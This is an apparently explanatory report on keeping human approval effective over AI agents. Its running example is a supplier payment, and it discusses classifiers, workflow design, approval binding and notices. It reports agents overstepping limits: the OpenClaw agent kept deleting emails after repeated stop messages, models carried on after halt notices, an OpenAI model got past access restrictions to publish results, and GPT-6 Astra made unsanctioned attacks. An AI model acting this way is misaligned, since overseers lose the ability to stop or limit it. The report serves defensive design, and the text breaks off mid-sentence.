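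In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged consent. In one, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence". The same problem could arise with a payment agent if the officer wrote "please sort out this supplier's invoices". A classifier would have to decide whether sorting out includes paying, and if it wrongly decided that it does, the record would show an approval the officer never gave.

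The user usually isn't consulted when the classifier blocks an action either. The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If there is no screen on which to ask, the process ends. According to Anthropic's later account, the agent may also ask the user for approval after a block. The user can still interrupt, but the classifier now decides which actions to allow.

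Anthropic justifies this by arguing that users reviewing permission prompts stopped few dangerous actions. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to the engineering article, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 announcement. Those rates alone prove little, since most of the requests were probably harmless. A controlled study gives better evidence. A research vendor working for Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so a tester reviewing its approvals would have caught about 5% of its misses.

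This is strong evidence against relying on someone who clicks through prompts all day, but much weaker evidence about a finance officer who sees three large payments a week and is accountable for each one. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Claude Code also applies rules that block certain actions before the classifier evaluates them, so an organisation can prohibit an action without relying on the classifier.

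Automated approval is also spreading beyond programming. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

### What a miss rate means over 10,000 actions

A miss rate of 17% does not mean that 1,700 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous ones that slip through. It is a share of the dangerous actions only, so the number missed depends on how many dangerous actions an agent attempts:

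missed actions = dangerous actions × miss rate

The false alarms, by contrast, come from the harmless actions. Using Anthropic's figures for the full process, 10,000 actions work out like this.

| Dangerous actions among the 10,000 | Missed at 17% | Missed at 5.7% | Harmless actions blocked at 0.4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 40 |
| 100 | 17 | 5.7 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 170 | 57 | 36 |

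In the top row, the classifier has a 17% miss rate and blocks about 48 actions, only eight of which are dangerous. An operator who reviews a few of the blocked actions might conclude that the classifier is overcautious, even though it has let one or two dangerous actions through unnoticed.

The 17% is also uncertain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%, or 9 to 30 missed actions in the middle row. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. They don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

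An average over all actions also hides how serious each miss is. Failing to catch one €48,000 payment matters more than needlessly blocking forty file searches. A company could reasonably use a classifier with these error rates for most of an agent's work and still require a person to approve payments.

### The OpenClaw inbox

With auto mode, a model decides whether a person needs to be involved. In a case from February 2026, a person was already involved. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had told her agent to wait. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions through a messaging app. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and includes a description of the screenshot she posted.

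Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". She said this had worked well for some time on a small trial inbox. On her real inbox, which was far larger, the agent began deleting emails without her approval.

The screenshot shows that Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini. She killed the agent's processes there by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

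Yue said the size of the inbox had triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold both the conversation and the emails it reads. When the window fills up, the agent's software compacts older material into a shorter summary. Yue believed her instruction to wait was lost in this step. If so, the model continued clearing the inbox without that instruction in its context.

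That diagnosis fits what happened, but it relies on her account, as do the earlier success with the trial inbox and her rush to the computer. The screenshot supports the order of events, although it also comes from her. When she asked the agent afterwards, it apologised and said it would save her request as a permanent rule, but the same model generated that reply, so it can't confirm the cause. It is also unclear how much she lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, says "hundreds" of emails, but an AI system wrote that summary. Some of the emails may have been recoverable for a while, since at least one command moved emails to the trash.

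Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting. It explains less well why the agent continued after 6:01, because the three stop messages were new and summarizing older material would not have removed them. The agent may have been working through commands without reading new messages, or the model may have read them and continued. Yue's account doesn't show which happened, and the two problems need different fixes.

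### A rule in the prompt and a rule outside the model

Tom's Hardware reported that other users told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a message containing only the word "stop". If they were right, the program itself would have acted on that word, whereas her longer messages went to the model to interpret. She had no reason to expect a more emphatic message to work less well.

A rule in a prompt is part of the text a model uses to produce its next action. It works if the text is still there, the model applies it to the case at hand, and nothing else in the text outweighs it. A rule enforced outside the model is a check in other software that holds or blocks the action whatever the model produces. If Yue's agent had used an email login that could read and label messages but not delete them, its deletions would have failed after it lost her instruction, probably with some odd messages.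 Killing the processes also stopped the agent from outside the model, but it came late and Yue had to go to the computer to do it.

The permanent rule that the agent promised to save is still a prompt instruction. OpenClaw keeps such rules in a file that survives compaction, which would have helped with the failure Yue described, but the model still has to read and follow them.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a harmless task, checking the health of a server, and after the first or second command sent a notice that the operator had halted the work. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, did not stop in any of 40 runs and issued about 2.5 more commands on average. In half of the runs, the notice appeared in the output of the agent's own command, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other 20, it appeared as a message in the conversation,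 and the agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the task.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs under the same set-up. In another experiment, Munirathinam added a small program that ended the agent's run as soon as the halt notice appeared. The program stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when he relied on the models to stop themselves.

The perfect score is no surprise, because the program's only job was to end the run. The study is also small, and its models were old by the end of 2026. Agents may have ignored the notices in command output because developers train them to distrust instructions in tool results, which could come from an attacker. That would not explain the 20 runs in which the agent acknowledged a message in the conversation and carried on.

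Newer models also respond differently depending on where a "no" comes from. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this with questions that had no answer in the material the agents could search. When the search tool itself refused, three models declined to answer 83.7% of the time on average, up from 24.4%. A prompt instruction alone raised their rate only to 32.3%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 instead declined more often with the prompt (17.3%) than with the tool's refusal (3.2%). Declining to answer a question is very different from obeying a person who cancels a payment, but a company that replaces the model in its agent shouldn't assume that a stop message that worked before will still work.

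### Why tests and incidents disagree about obedience

In controlled tests using short retail tasks, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* that three recent models carried out none of 300 actions that a user had rejected. However, OpenAI's reports from the same year describe models that went past clear limits.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI quickly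 closed the public submission, but this could not undo the disclosure because other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record entries cited it.

OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access after retraining it and adding new safeguards. One safeguard is a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI added it because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result that nobody would have approved. A model or person who judges one action at a time can miss this.

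OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for accurately telling users what it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without checking with the user. Jain described a trade-off, because OpenAI also wants models to keep going when a task gets hard, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at that.

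Part of the disagreement comes from task length. The retail tests ran for 10 to 18 turns, with the user's decision still in the model's context. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and that training them on this helped. Long tasks also give a rare failure more chances to happen. If a model disregards a rejection in one of every 1,000 short tasks on average, and each opportunity is independent, the chance of at least one failure is 26% over 300 tasks. It rises to 63% over 1,000 tasks, or over one very long job with as many opportunities.

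Ambiguity explains some of the rest. A customer who rejects the cancellation of a particular order leaves little to interpret, but a limit such as "stay within the task" requires the model to judge at every step what the task includes. Other instructions may also conflict with the limit, as the contest's did. "Only to Slack" was clear, but it conflicted with another instruction, and the model should have followed the user's.

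A test has a fixed number of trials, so it gives a failure rate, but only for the situations its designers thought of. An incident report shows that a failure can happen but not how often, because nobody reports the sessions in which the model followed instructions. Test results also depend on how much the task rewards persistence. An agent gains little by persisting after a retail order is rejected, whereas a hard contest or a security exercise rewards it for finding another way.

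Two assessments of the released GPT-6 Astra show how much test design can affect the result. OpenAI reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of simulated security exercise runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Eastern Eye, the institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation. A more capable model may also complete more of the attacks it starts.

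Forgetting and ambiguity don't explain everything the institute saw. In some runs, the instructions ruled out anything not listed, and the model noted in its reasoning that an action was outside the limits before taking it. A longer memory or a clearer instruction wouldn't have helped, because the model had the rule and understood it.

OpenAI's publications since October have put more weight on controls outside the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, lists sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside model training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that document, describes a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research task having its own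 way to shut down. If the finance officer's company had a similar system, a stop order would no longer depend on how the agent interpreted it. But an instant payment can go out in far less than 35 seconds, and stopping the model's output doesn't cancel an instruction the agent has already sent to the bank.

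## How an action can run before, or in spite of, the human decision

Even if the company has set its permissions correctly and the agent asks the finance officer about the €48,000 payment as instructed, the officer's answer still has to reach the component that makes the payment. If the software runs its steps in the wrong order or never uses the answer, the payment can go through even though the officer said no.

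### How a workflow waits for a person

LangGraph is a toolkit for building agents as graphs, in which each node is a step and the arrows show which step can come next. LangChain's *Interrupts*, part of the toolkit's documentation, explains how such a workflow waits for a person. For the supplier payment, the sequence would be:

1. The approval step calls a function named `interrupt` with the question and the payment details.
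2. LangGraph saves the state of the workflow and passes the question to the company's own application, which shows it to the officer.
3. The workflow waits until the application sends an answer, whether that takes a minute or a week.
4. The application restarts the workflow, supplying the officer's answer and the identifier of the saved state.
5. The answer becomes the result of the `interrupt` call, and the code that follows decides what to do with it.

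Other tools work similarly. In Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, a workflow stays in the WAITING_FOR_INPUT state until somebody fills in a form or a program sends the answer. In AWS Step Functions, the workflow issues a token and pauses. A separate approval application then shows the reviewer the question and uses the token to report success or failure, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*.

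The pause stops only this workflow, so any other program with access to the company's bank account can still pay from it. The officer's answer is also a value, such as true or false, that the tool passes to the next piece of code. A "false" stops the payment only if a developer wrote code to stop it in that case.

### Paying before asking, and paying twice

A developer might write the payment step like this, perhaps because the bank's "create payment" function sounded as if it only prepared a payment:

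```
step pay_invoice:
    bank.create_payment(invoice)      # the money leaves here
    answer = ask_officer(invoice)     # the workflow pauses here
    if answer == "approve":
        set_status(invoice, "paid")
    else:
        set_status(invoice, "rejected")
```

If the officer clicks Reject, the invoice gets the status "rejected", but the money left before the question appeared on the screen.

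In LangGraph, this flow has a second fault. When the workflow resumes, LangGraph restarts the whole step, so every line before the pause runs again. The officer's answer therefore triggers a second payment of €48,000, even if the answer is no, and the supplier receives €96,000 in total.

LangChain advises developers to place effects after the pause, if possible in a separate step. Anything before the pause should be idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. A bank can make payments idempotent by accepting a unique key with each request and ignoring any repeat request with the same key. In the faulty flow, such a key would reduce the loss to €48,000, but the first payment would still go out before the officer answered.

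Payments can also repeat after a correct approval. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a payment request that reaches the remote service, but the confirmation is lost on the way back. Software that simply retries may then pay twice on one approval. Their system, EffectMatch, marks an approval as used before it sends anything, so neither a retry nor a crash makes it available again. The drawback is that a payment that never reached the bank may need a new approval.

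A restart can attach the officer's answer to the wrong question. If one step asks several questions, LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. Suppose a step asks "Is the new account number correct?" only when the supplier's file shows an unverified account, and then asks "Pay €48,000?" The officer answers yes to the account question, but meanwhile a colleague has marked the account as verified. When the step restarts, it skips the account question and applies the officer's yes to "Pay €48,000?" The payment goes out although the officer never saw that question. LangChain therefore warns developers not to skip questions conditionally within a step.

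### A branch that does not wait

Workflows often run two branches in parallel to save time. One branch might ask an officer to approve a payment while the other sends it. If both start at 14:00:00 and the bank accepts the instruction two seconds later, a rejection at 14:10 is too late, even though the approval step worked as its developer intended.

The same problem affects automatic checks. By default, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs its checks on a user's request at the same time as the agent, and OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a check flags the request. A contributor to *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a thread on LangChain's forum, recommends running the check first if the developer can't accept that risk. A human review takes minutes rather than a fraction of a second, so a branch running in parallel with it has far longer to act.

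LangGraph limits the problem somewhat, because pausing a run keeps its later steps waiting. A reply in *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow* explains that a developer can't pause one step and let the rest of the run continue. But a pause can't recall a payment that a parallel branch has already sent, and it doesn't affect separate programs. If the company has a nightly job that pays every invoice marked "matched", the job will pay this one unless somebody makes it check for the officer's approval.

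### A Reject that no step reads

In an example from Elastic's documentation, a workflow pauses while an analyst decides whether to isolate a computer, meaning to cut it off from the network. The isolation step has an `if` condition that lets it run only when the analyst approves. Another step then adds a comment to the case file, reading "isolated" if the analyst approved and "no action" otherwise.

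The example is correct as Elastic wrote it, but the analyst's control depends entirely on that one line. If somebody deletes it, the workflow still pauses, shows the form and accepts a refusal, but then isolates the computer anyway. The comment in the case file still reads "no action", because the software bases it on the analyst's answer and doesn't check what happened to the computer. A payment workflow with the same fault would send a refused payment and record it as "not paid".

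Deng and colleagues replayed public workflows from n8n, a tool for connecting applications, and found that a few still performed the action that needed approval after it was rejected. Some sent a customer a reply or published a social media post without checking the approval value. Another correctly sent the rejection to its own branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" into the status field.

A developer can also write a check that treats a refusal as approval. In Python, any text that isn't empty counts as true, so if the approval page sends the word "reject" and the code reads `if answer: pay`, the company pays. LangGraph checks the answer only if the developer declares the expected type using one of the supported Python types. If the developer asks for a true-or-false value this way, LangGraph raises an error when it receives "reject". If the developer uses a plain JSON schema instead,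 LangGraph displays the schema but doesn't enforce it.

### Approvals that outlive the facts, and withdrawals that arrive nowhere

Because a workflow can wait for days, the situation may change between the question and the payment. Suppose the account holds €60,000 and the company must always keep €10,000 in reserve. The officer approves the €48,000 payment, which would leave €12,000. Before the workflow resumes, another approved payment of €5,000 goes out. Sending the €48,000 would now leave €7,000, less than the required reserve, but a workflow that has stored only the approval will still send it.

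Deng and colleagues reproduced this fault with simulated banking tools in Agno, a framework for building agents. A transfer was approved on the condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another authorised payment settled first, and the transfer ran anyway. In its current documentation, LangChain tells developers to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause rather than assume they haven't changed.

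Some designs require a new check after a person approves an action. In *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a control layer for agents, approval changes the recorded state without releasing the action. The software then evaluates the action again under the current rules. *Right to History* (2026) sends an approved action back through all the checks, since the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. Zhang and colleagues go further and tie each approval to a particular version of the task's state. If the company blocks the supplier after the officer approves the invoice, the approval lapses.

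Rechecking the rules catches only changes that a rule covers, such as a blocked supplier or a low reserve. It misses changes that would have mattered only to the officer, such as a note in the file that the goods arrived damaged. Tying the approval to a version of the state can also catch the note if the state includes it, but the officer will then have to answer the same question again after irrelevant edits. For a €48,000 payment, the extra questions are probably worth it.

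The officer may also change their mind after approving a payment. Suppose they approve it at 14:10 and it joins a queue for the 17:00 bank run. At 14:12, the supplier phones to say that the invoice is a forgery. The officer has almost three hours to stop the payment, but in Elastic, a waiting step accepts only the first response and rejects later ones. This prevents conflicting answers when several people can respond to the same message. It also means that the officer can't correct a yes by sending a no. They need a separate way to cancel the workflow or remove the payment from the queue.

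In the Agno tests, Deng and colleagues had the user withdraw an approved transfer and approve a different one in the same message. The software executed the old transfer before it processed that message, because it stored the approval separately from the conversation and the withdrawal, which arrived only as conversation text, had not cancelled the stored approval. A withdrawal must therefore change the stored approval itself, and the component that pays must check that approval just before paying.

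### A corrected payment flow

This version avoids the faults described so far:

```
step prepare:
    request = fixed copy of supplier, account and amount, with a unique id

step ask:
    answer = ask_officer(request)              # the workflow pauses here

step pay:                                      # starts only after "ask" has finished
    if answer is not exactly "approve": stop
    if the officer has withdrawn request.id: stop
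    if supplier details changed or reserve too low: return to prepare
    bank.create_payment(request, key = request.id)
```

The workflow copies the invoice in a separate step because restarting "ask" would otherwise copy it again, possibly after somebody had changed it. In that case, the workflow would pay a different version from the one the officer approved.

A small gap remains between the last check and the payment. If the officer withdraws approval during that gap, the payment still goes through. The company can narrow the gap by having the payment system check for withdrawn approval and release the money in one indivisible operation.

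The more serious weakness is that the flow controls only payments that go through it. If the agent can log in to the bank by itself, it can call `create_payment` without reaching the "ask" step.

### Why a log entry authorises nothing

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that addresses this weakness. In its main example, a coding agent proposes a change to a program, a reviewer reads and approves the change, and the workflow then merges it into the protected version of the code. A payment has the same structure, with the bank transfer in place of the merge.

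Most systems store the approval outside the workflow, as a click in an interface or a line in a log. A line in the company's log such as "14:10, finance officer, approved" doesn't identify the version of the invoice, the account number or the rules that applied. A more detailed line would still only describe a past event, and the payment would go out even if the line were missing, unless the component that pays has to read it first.

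The company needs approval binding, a technical check that the action about to run is the one the person approved, under the same conditions. In the guarded-commit design, the officer's decision goes into a ledger, a record where the software can add entries but can't change old ones. The entry includes the evidence the officer saw. A small program called the commit adapter then compares the entry with the pending payment and contacts the bank only if they match.

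The adapter must also be the only component that holds the bank credential, the password or key that lets a program pay. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this credential confinement. Before agents, they note, the person who approved a merge on GitHub usually held the login that authorised it, so approving and merging went together. Now the agent's process may hold the login while the reviewer reads the change somewhere else, so the agent can merge without the reviewer's approval.

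To confine the credential, a company can issue the adapter a short-lived key that works for only one payment, block the agent's network access to the bank, or run the agent in a sandbox from which it can only ask the adapter to act. Like Kiro, Claude Code and Cursor can typically access the user's own credentials when they run a terminal command, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues.

A workflow may have a second credential to protect. In the AWS arrangement, the approval application holds a credential that it uses to report the reviewer's answer. This credential can't be used to make payments, but anyone who holds it can submit an approval, so the agent shouldn't have it either.

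OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the effect. In a workflow with several agents, OpenAI's input checks run only for the first agent, and its output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. An agent in the middle could, for example, pay a supplier without triggering either check.

### The four conditions

Before the adapter pays, all four of these conditions must hold:

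1. Coverage of every path. Every route through the workflow that leads to the payment includes an approval of the right kind. The route that the workflow actually took is one of those routes, and somebody gave the required approval on it.
2. Pinned policy and record state. When the transaction starts, the software fixes the version of the approval policy and the part of the ledger that apply to it. The decision must have been made under that same version and that same part of the ledger.
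3. Identity of the approved item. The software computes a hash of the approved payment, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. The payment that the adapter is about to send must have the same hash. If the officer lowers the amount to €45,000, the ledger stores hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
4. Valid reuse or automation. An earlier decision counts again only if the policy is unchanged, the circumstances match and the earlier reviewer's authority is still good. The software must also write a new ledger entry that leads back to an original decision. If an automatic rule approves the payment, the checks that the policy requires for that rule must have passed.

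If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the payment. Suppose the officer approves €48,000 to one account, and then a "corrected" invoice arrives with a different account number. The log still contains "approved", but the hashes no longer match, so the payment is blocked. The officer's "don't ask again" tick from March would fail too, because it was for a €300 invoice and the circumstances don't match.

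Pinning the policy lets an auditor later reconstruct the decision under the rules that applied to it, but it also creates a difficulty. If the finance director blocks the supplier while the officer is deciding, all four conditions may still hold, because none of them requires rechecking the supplier or checking for a later withdrawal. A company that adopts the design should add both checks, as in the corrected flow.

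Other studies from 2026 found agents taking broader actions than people had approved. In *Bank-World* (2026), one agent transferred a larger sum while its request for that sum was still pending. Zhang and colleagues show that even a request that exactly matches what was approved can have effects nobody approved. In their example, the approved change marks an invoice as paid, but a database rule also creates a notification. EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed and undoes it all if the list differs from what the application approved. In tests on 206 business tasks, it stopped every incorrect change that they tried and allowed every correct one. But it can only undo changes that the database is still holding back. Once a payment request has gone to an outside bank, EffectMatch can stop the steps that follow but can't retrieve the money.

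### Finding a path around the officer

The condition on coverage is easiest to see in a small graph:

```
start → match invoice → officer → pay
              │                    ↑
              └→ urgent supplier ──┘
```

The lower branch sends urgent invoices straight to payment without asking the officer to approve them. A developer may have added it so that these suppliers don't have to wait. A test with an ordinary invoice won't reveal the bypass, because the workflow still asks the officer to approve that one.

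*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to find such branches. The software removes every human step from the graph and checks whether the payment can still be reached from the start. If it can't, every path to the payment goes through a person. In the graph above, the payment can still be reached through "urgent supplier", and the software can report that route as the one to fix. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of steps and arrows, so the method is practical for large workflows. Checking only that the graph contains a human step is faster, but the graph above would pass that check despite the bypass.

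Some actions also require a specific kind of approval. If a clerk may approve payments up to €10,000 and only the officer may approve larger ones, a branch that sends a €48,000 payment to the clerk includes a human step but not the required approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore record which approval each branch requires.

Coverage shows that the workflow goes through the officer before it reaches the bank, but not that it stops when the officer refuses. The graph has a single arrow from the officer to the payment, so a workflow that made the payment whether the officer approved or refused would pass the test. As Deng and colleagues point out, the n8n workflows that ignored a rejection all contained an approval step, and checking the source for such a step didn't reveal the fault.

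The graph may also be out of date or incomplete. Some frameworks let an agent add steps while it is running, and a graph drawn earlier won't show them, so the guarded-commit design checks the path again at the moment of payment. The software that runs the workflow records the steps taken, without input from the language model.

### How well Guarded Commits has been tested

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the path check on 999 invented workflow plans. Some were sound, and others had an approval step that was missing, of the wrong kind or present on only some of the paths. The check accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one, which shows that it works as intended on the faults its designers thought of. The researchers describe this as a unit test, and it didn't involve a live agent, a real credential or anyone trying to get around the adapter.

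They also replayed 271,035 records of human decisions from three public collections. Of these, 252,386 included the item the person had decided on, and the recomputed hash matched the stored one every time. A company could therefore determine later exactly which version someone approved. The replay didn't test whether the adapter blocks unapproved actions, and none of the records contained proof of the reviewer's authority.

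The records provide more evidence about reusing old decisions. The researchers simulated a workflow that skips the review and reuses an earlier decision when the recorded circumstances match exactly. They then compared the reused decision with what the person had actually decided.

| Human decision | Records | Reviews skipped | Reused decision differed from the person's (share of all records) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
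| Merging code written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Publishing machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Accepting writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% |

For writing suggestions, about 38% of the reused decisions (27.6 ÷ 72.0) differed from the person's own. The software compared the preceding text and the prompt, but people evidently considered other things too. A wrong writing suggestion does little harm, but the same weakness could be expensive with payments. Two identical invoices may be for two separate orders, or they may be one bill sent twice. If the software compares only the invoices, it will reuse the officer's approval in both cases.

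An automatic rule did worse. It skipped review of short, supposedly low-risk translations that had passed certain checks, but people had edited about 63% of the translations it let through. An edit is milder than a rejection, and some edits only made the text smoother. Still, the rule had met every check set for it. With the ledger, the researchers could trace the extra disagreements to that one rule.

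None of the existing systems that Bindschaedler and colleagues surveyed met all four conditions without further configuration. But they haven't compared their design with an approval process in use, so they can't say how many unauthorised actions it would prevent or how much it would slow people down. They acknowledge that the design adds little where a company's process already provides equivalent checks.

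The guarantee also depends on four components that the researchers assume work as designed: the transaction manager, the program that validates plans, the ledger service and the adapter. Someone who controls any of them can defeat the guarantee. For the supplier payment, an administrator could do this by replacing the adapter or copying its bank key. The design covers one decision-maker per approval, so a company that requires two signatures would have to extend it.

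The adapter can't check whether the officer made a good decision. If the forged invoice looked genuine and the officer approved it in two seconds, the hash matches, the path is correct, and the adapter sends the €48,000.

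## Whether the person is told in time to refuse

A workflow can correctly wait for the finance officer's answer but fail to notify the officer that it is waiting. The refusal margin is the time between a possible refusal and the irreversible effect. It depends on when the officer reads the notice, but the payment system often records only when it sent the notice.

### From created to answered

A notice about the €48,000 payment goes through six stages before it can lead to a refusal. The payment system can record some of these stages, but whether the others happened is a guess.

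| Stage | What the payment system can record | What remains a guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Created | The text and the time | Little |
| Sent | The address and the time | Whether the officer still uses that address |
| Delivered | Whether the receiving mail server accepted or returned the message | Whether it landed in the inbox or the junk folder |
| Opened | Whether someone using the officer's account opened it | Whether that person was the officer |
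| Understood | Nothing directly | Whether the officer realised that the money would leave at 14:05 |
| Answered | The answer, the account and the time | Whether the officer examined the payment first |

A log line such as "13:50, officer notified" may cover only the first two stages. Records of whether a message was opened can also be wrong, because some email programs load messages automatically and others block the signal that shows a message was opened.

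A reply is good evidence that the notice arrived. Silence is much harder to interpret, especially with a veto window, where the officer also stays silent to let a payment through. The log may look the same whether the officer read the notice and was content, was on holiday, or never saw it because it went to junk.

Sending the notice and waiting for the answer can also be separate steps. In *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example from the workflow software company Temporal, one piece of code announces the request and another waits for the decision. The example only prints the announcement on the screen of the computer running the workflow, but Temporal expects a real system to send an email or chat message instead. If a developer forgot to make that change, the workflow would wait its default five minutes for an officer who didn't know about the request. The five minutes start when the workflow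 begins to wait, whether or not anybody has seen the notice.

### How a notice goes astray

The simplest fault is that the message goes to someone who won't read it in time. The company's settings might still name an officer who has left, whose mailbox accepts messages that nobody reads. Or they might name the right officer, who is on holiday without a deputy.

Notices can also go to the wrong channel. If payment notices go to a shared mailbox that the finance team checks on Fridays, a fifteen-minute window on Tuesday will close before the team sees the notice. Too many messages can also delay a refusal. If the officer gets 300 automatic messages a week and three of them need a decision, the officer will probably stop opening them promptly, and more reminders will only add to the volume. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises developers to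 monitor the length of the approval queue so that they notice when reviews accumulate.

The officer may open a message at once and still not realize that it requires a decision. "Payment status update", for example, sounds like something to read later. AWS recommends that a review request include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the task history so far. These help the officer judge the payment, but an officer with a veto window also needs to know the deadline and what happens if they don't answer, and AWS doesn't list either.

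### What the system does with silence

The payment system has four options when the officer doesn't answer: keep waiting, cancel the payment, escalate to someone else, or proceed. In Temporal's example, silence cancels the action. Reduced to its logic, with the window set to fifteen minutes, the code looks like this:

```
answer = wait_for_officer(request, timeout = 15 minutes)
if answer is "approve": pay
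if answer is "reject":  stop
if there is no answer:  stop
```

Changing the last word from "stop" to "pay" turns the approval gate into a veto window. The officer can't see the change because the email and its two buttons stay the same. A reviewer has to read that line or, as Temporal suggests for its own example, leave a test request unanswered and see what happens.

AWS uses three tiers much like those in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, with a middle tier for medium-risk actions that "proceed with operator awareness". For actions that need approval, AWS treats the lack of a timeout or fallback as a mistake, because an agent could stall indefinitely when a reviewer is away. It recommends escalating to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, but lets the developer choose the default. If the developer chooses "pay", the payment goes through without approval when no reviewer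 responds, much as it would in the middle tier.

### When 30% of notices are opened too late

Suppose the company sends the officer 200 payment notices a month, and the officer has fifteen minutes to veto each payment. The officer opens 60 of the notices (30%) after the fifteen minutes have passed. The payment system has released the money for those 60 payments before the officer learns of them.

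The officer may also be unable to refuse some of the other 140 payments. If checking an invoice takes four minutes and cancelling takes 30 seconds, as before, the officer has to open the notice within ten and a half minutes. Suppose the officer opens 20 notices later than that but before the window closes. The officer then has no effective refusal for 80 payments, or 40% of the total, yet the company could truthfully report that the officer opened 70% of notices in time.

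If the officer would have refused five of the 200 payments, and those five are as likely as the rest to have late notices, two of the five go out anyway. A typical opening time can hide this, because the officer might open half of all notices within three minutes and still be too late to refuse the other 60.

The fallback setting determines what happens to those 60 payments.

| After fifteen minutes without an answer | The 60 payments |
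| --- | --- |
| Wait | Stay in the account until the officer answers |
| Cancel | Stay in the account, and someone has to resubmit the genuine ones |
| Escalate to the finance director | Depend on the director's answer, or on the setting for the director's silence |
| Proceed | Have all gone out |

Escalation helps less than it might seem to. If the director also misses 30% of deadlines, and the two people's absences are unrelated, both will miss the same notice 9% of the time, or for 18 payments a month. If they attend the same meetings, that could rise to nearly 60 payments. The director also needs time to respond, so the payment system has to hold the money for longer than the original fifteen minutes.

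### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Two cases that predate current AI show how notices fail in practice. Both involved software that followed fixed rules, but their records are public and unusually detailed.

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, reconstructed Knight's failure of 1 August 2012 in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

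Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, it installed new code for SMARS on seven of eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second technician to check. That server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, so the old function would no longer stop at that point.

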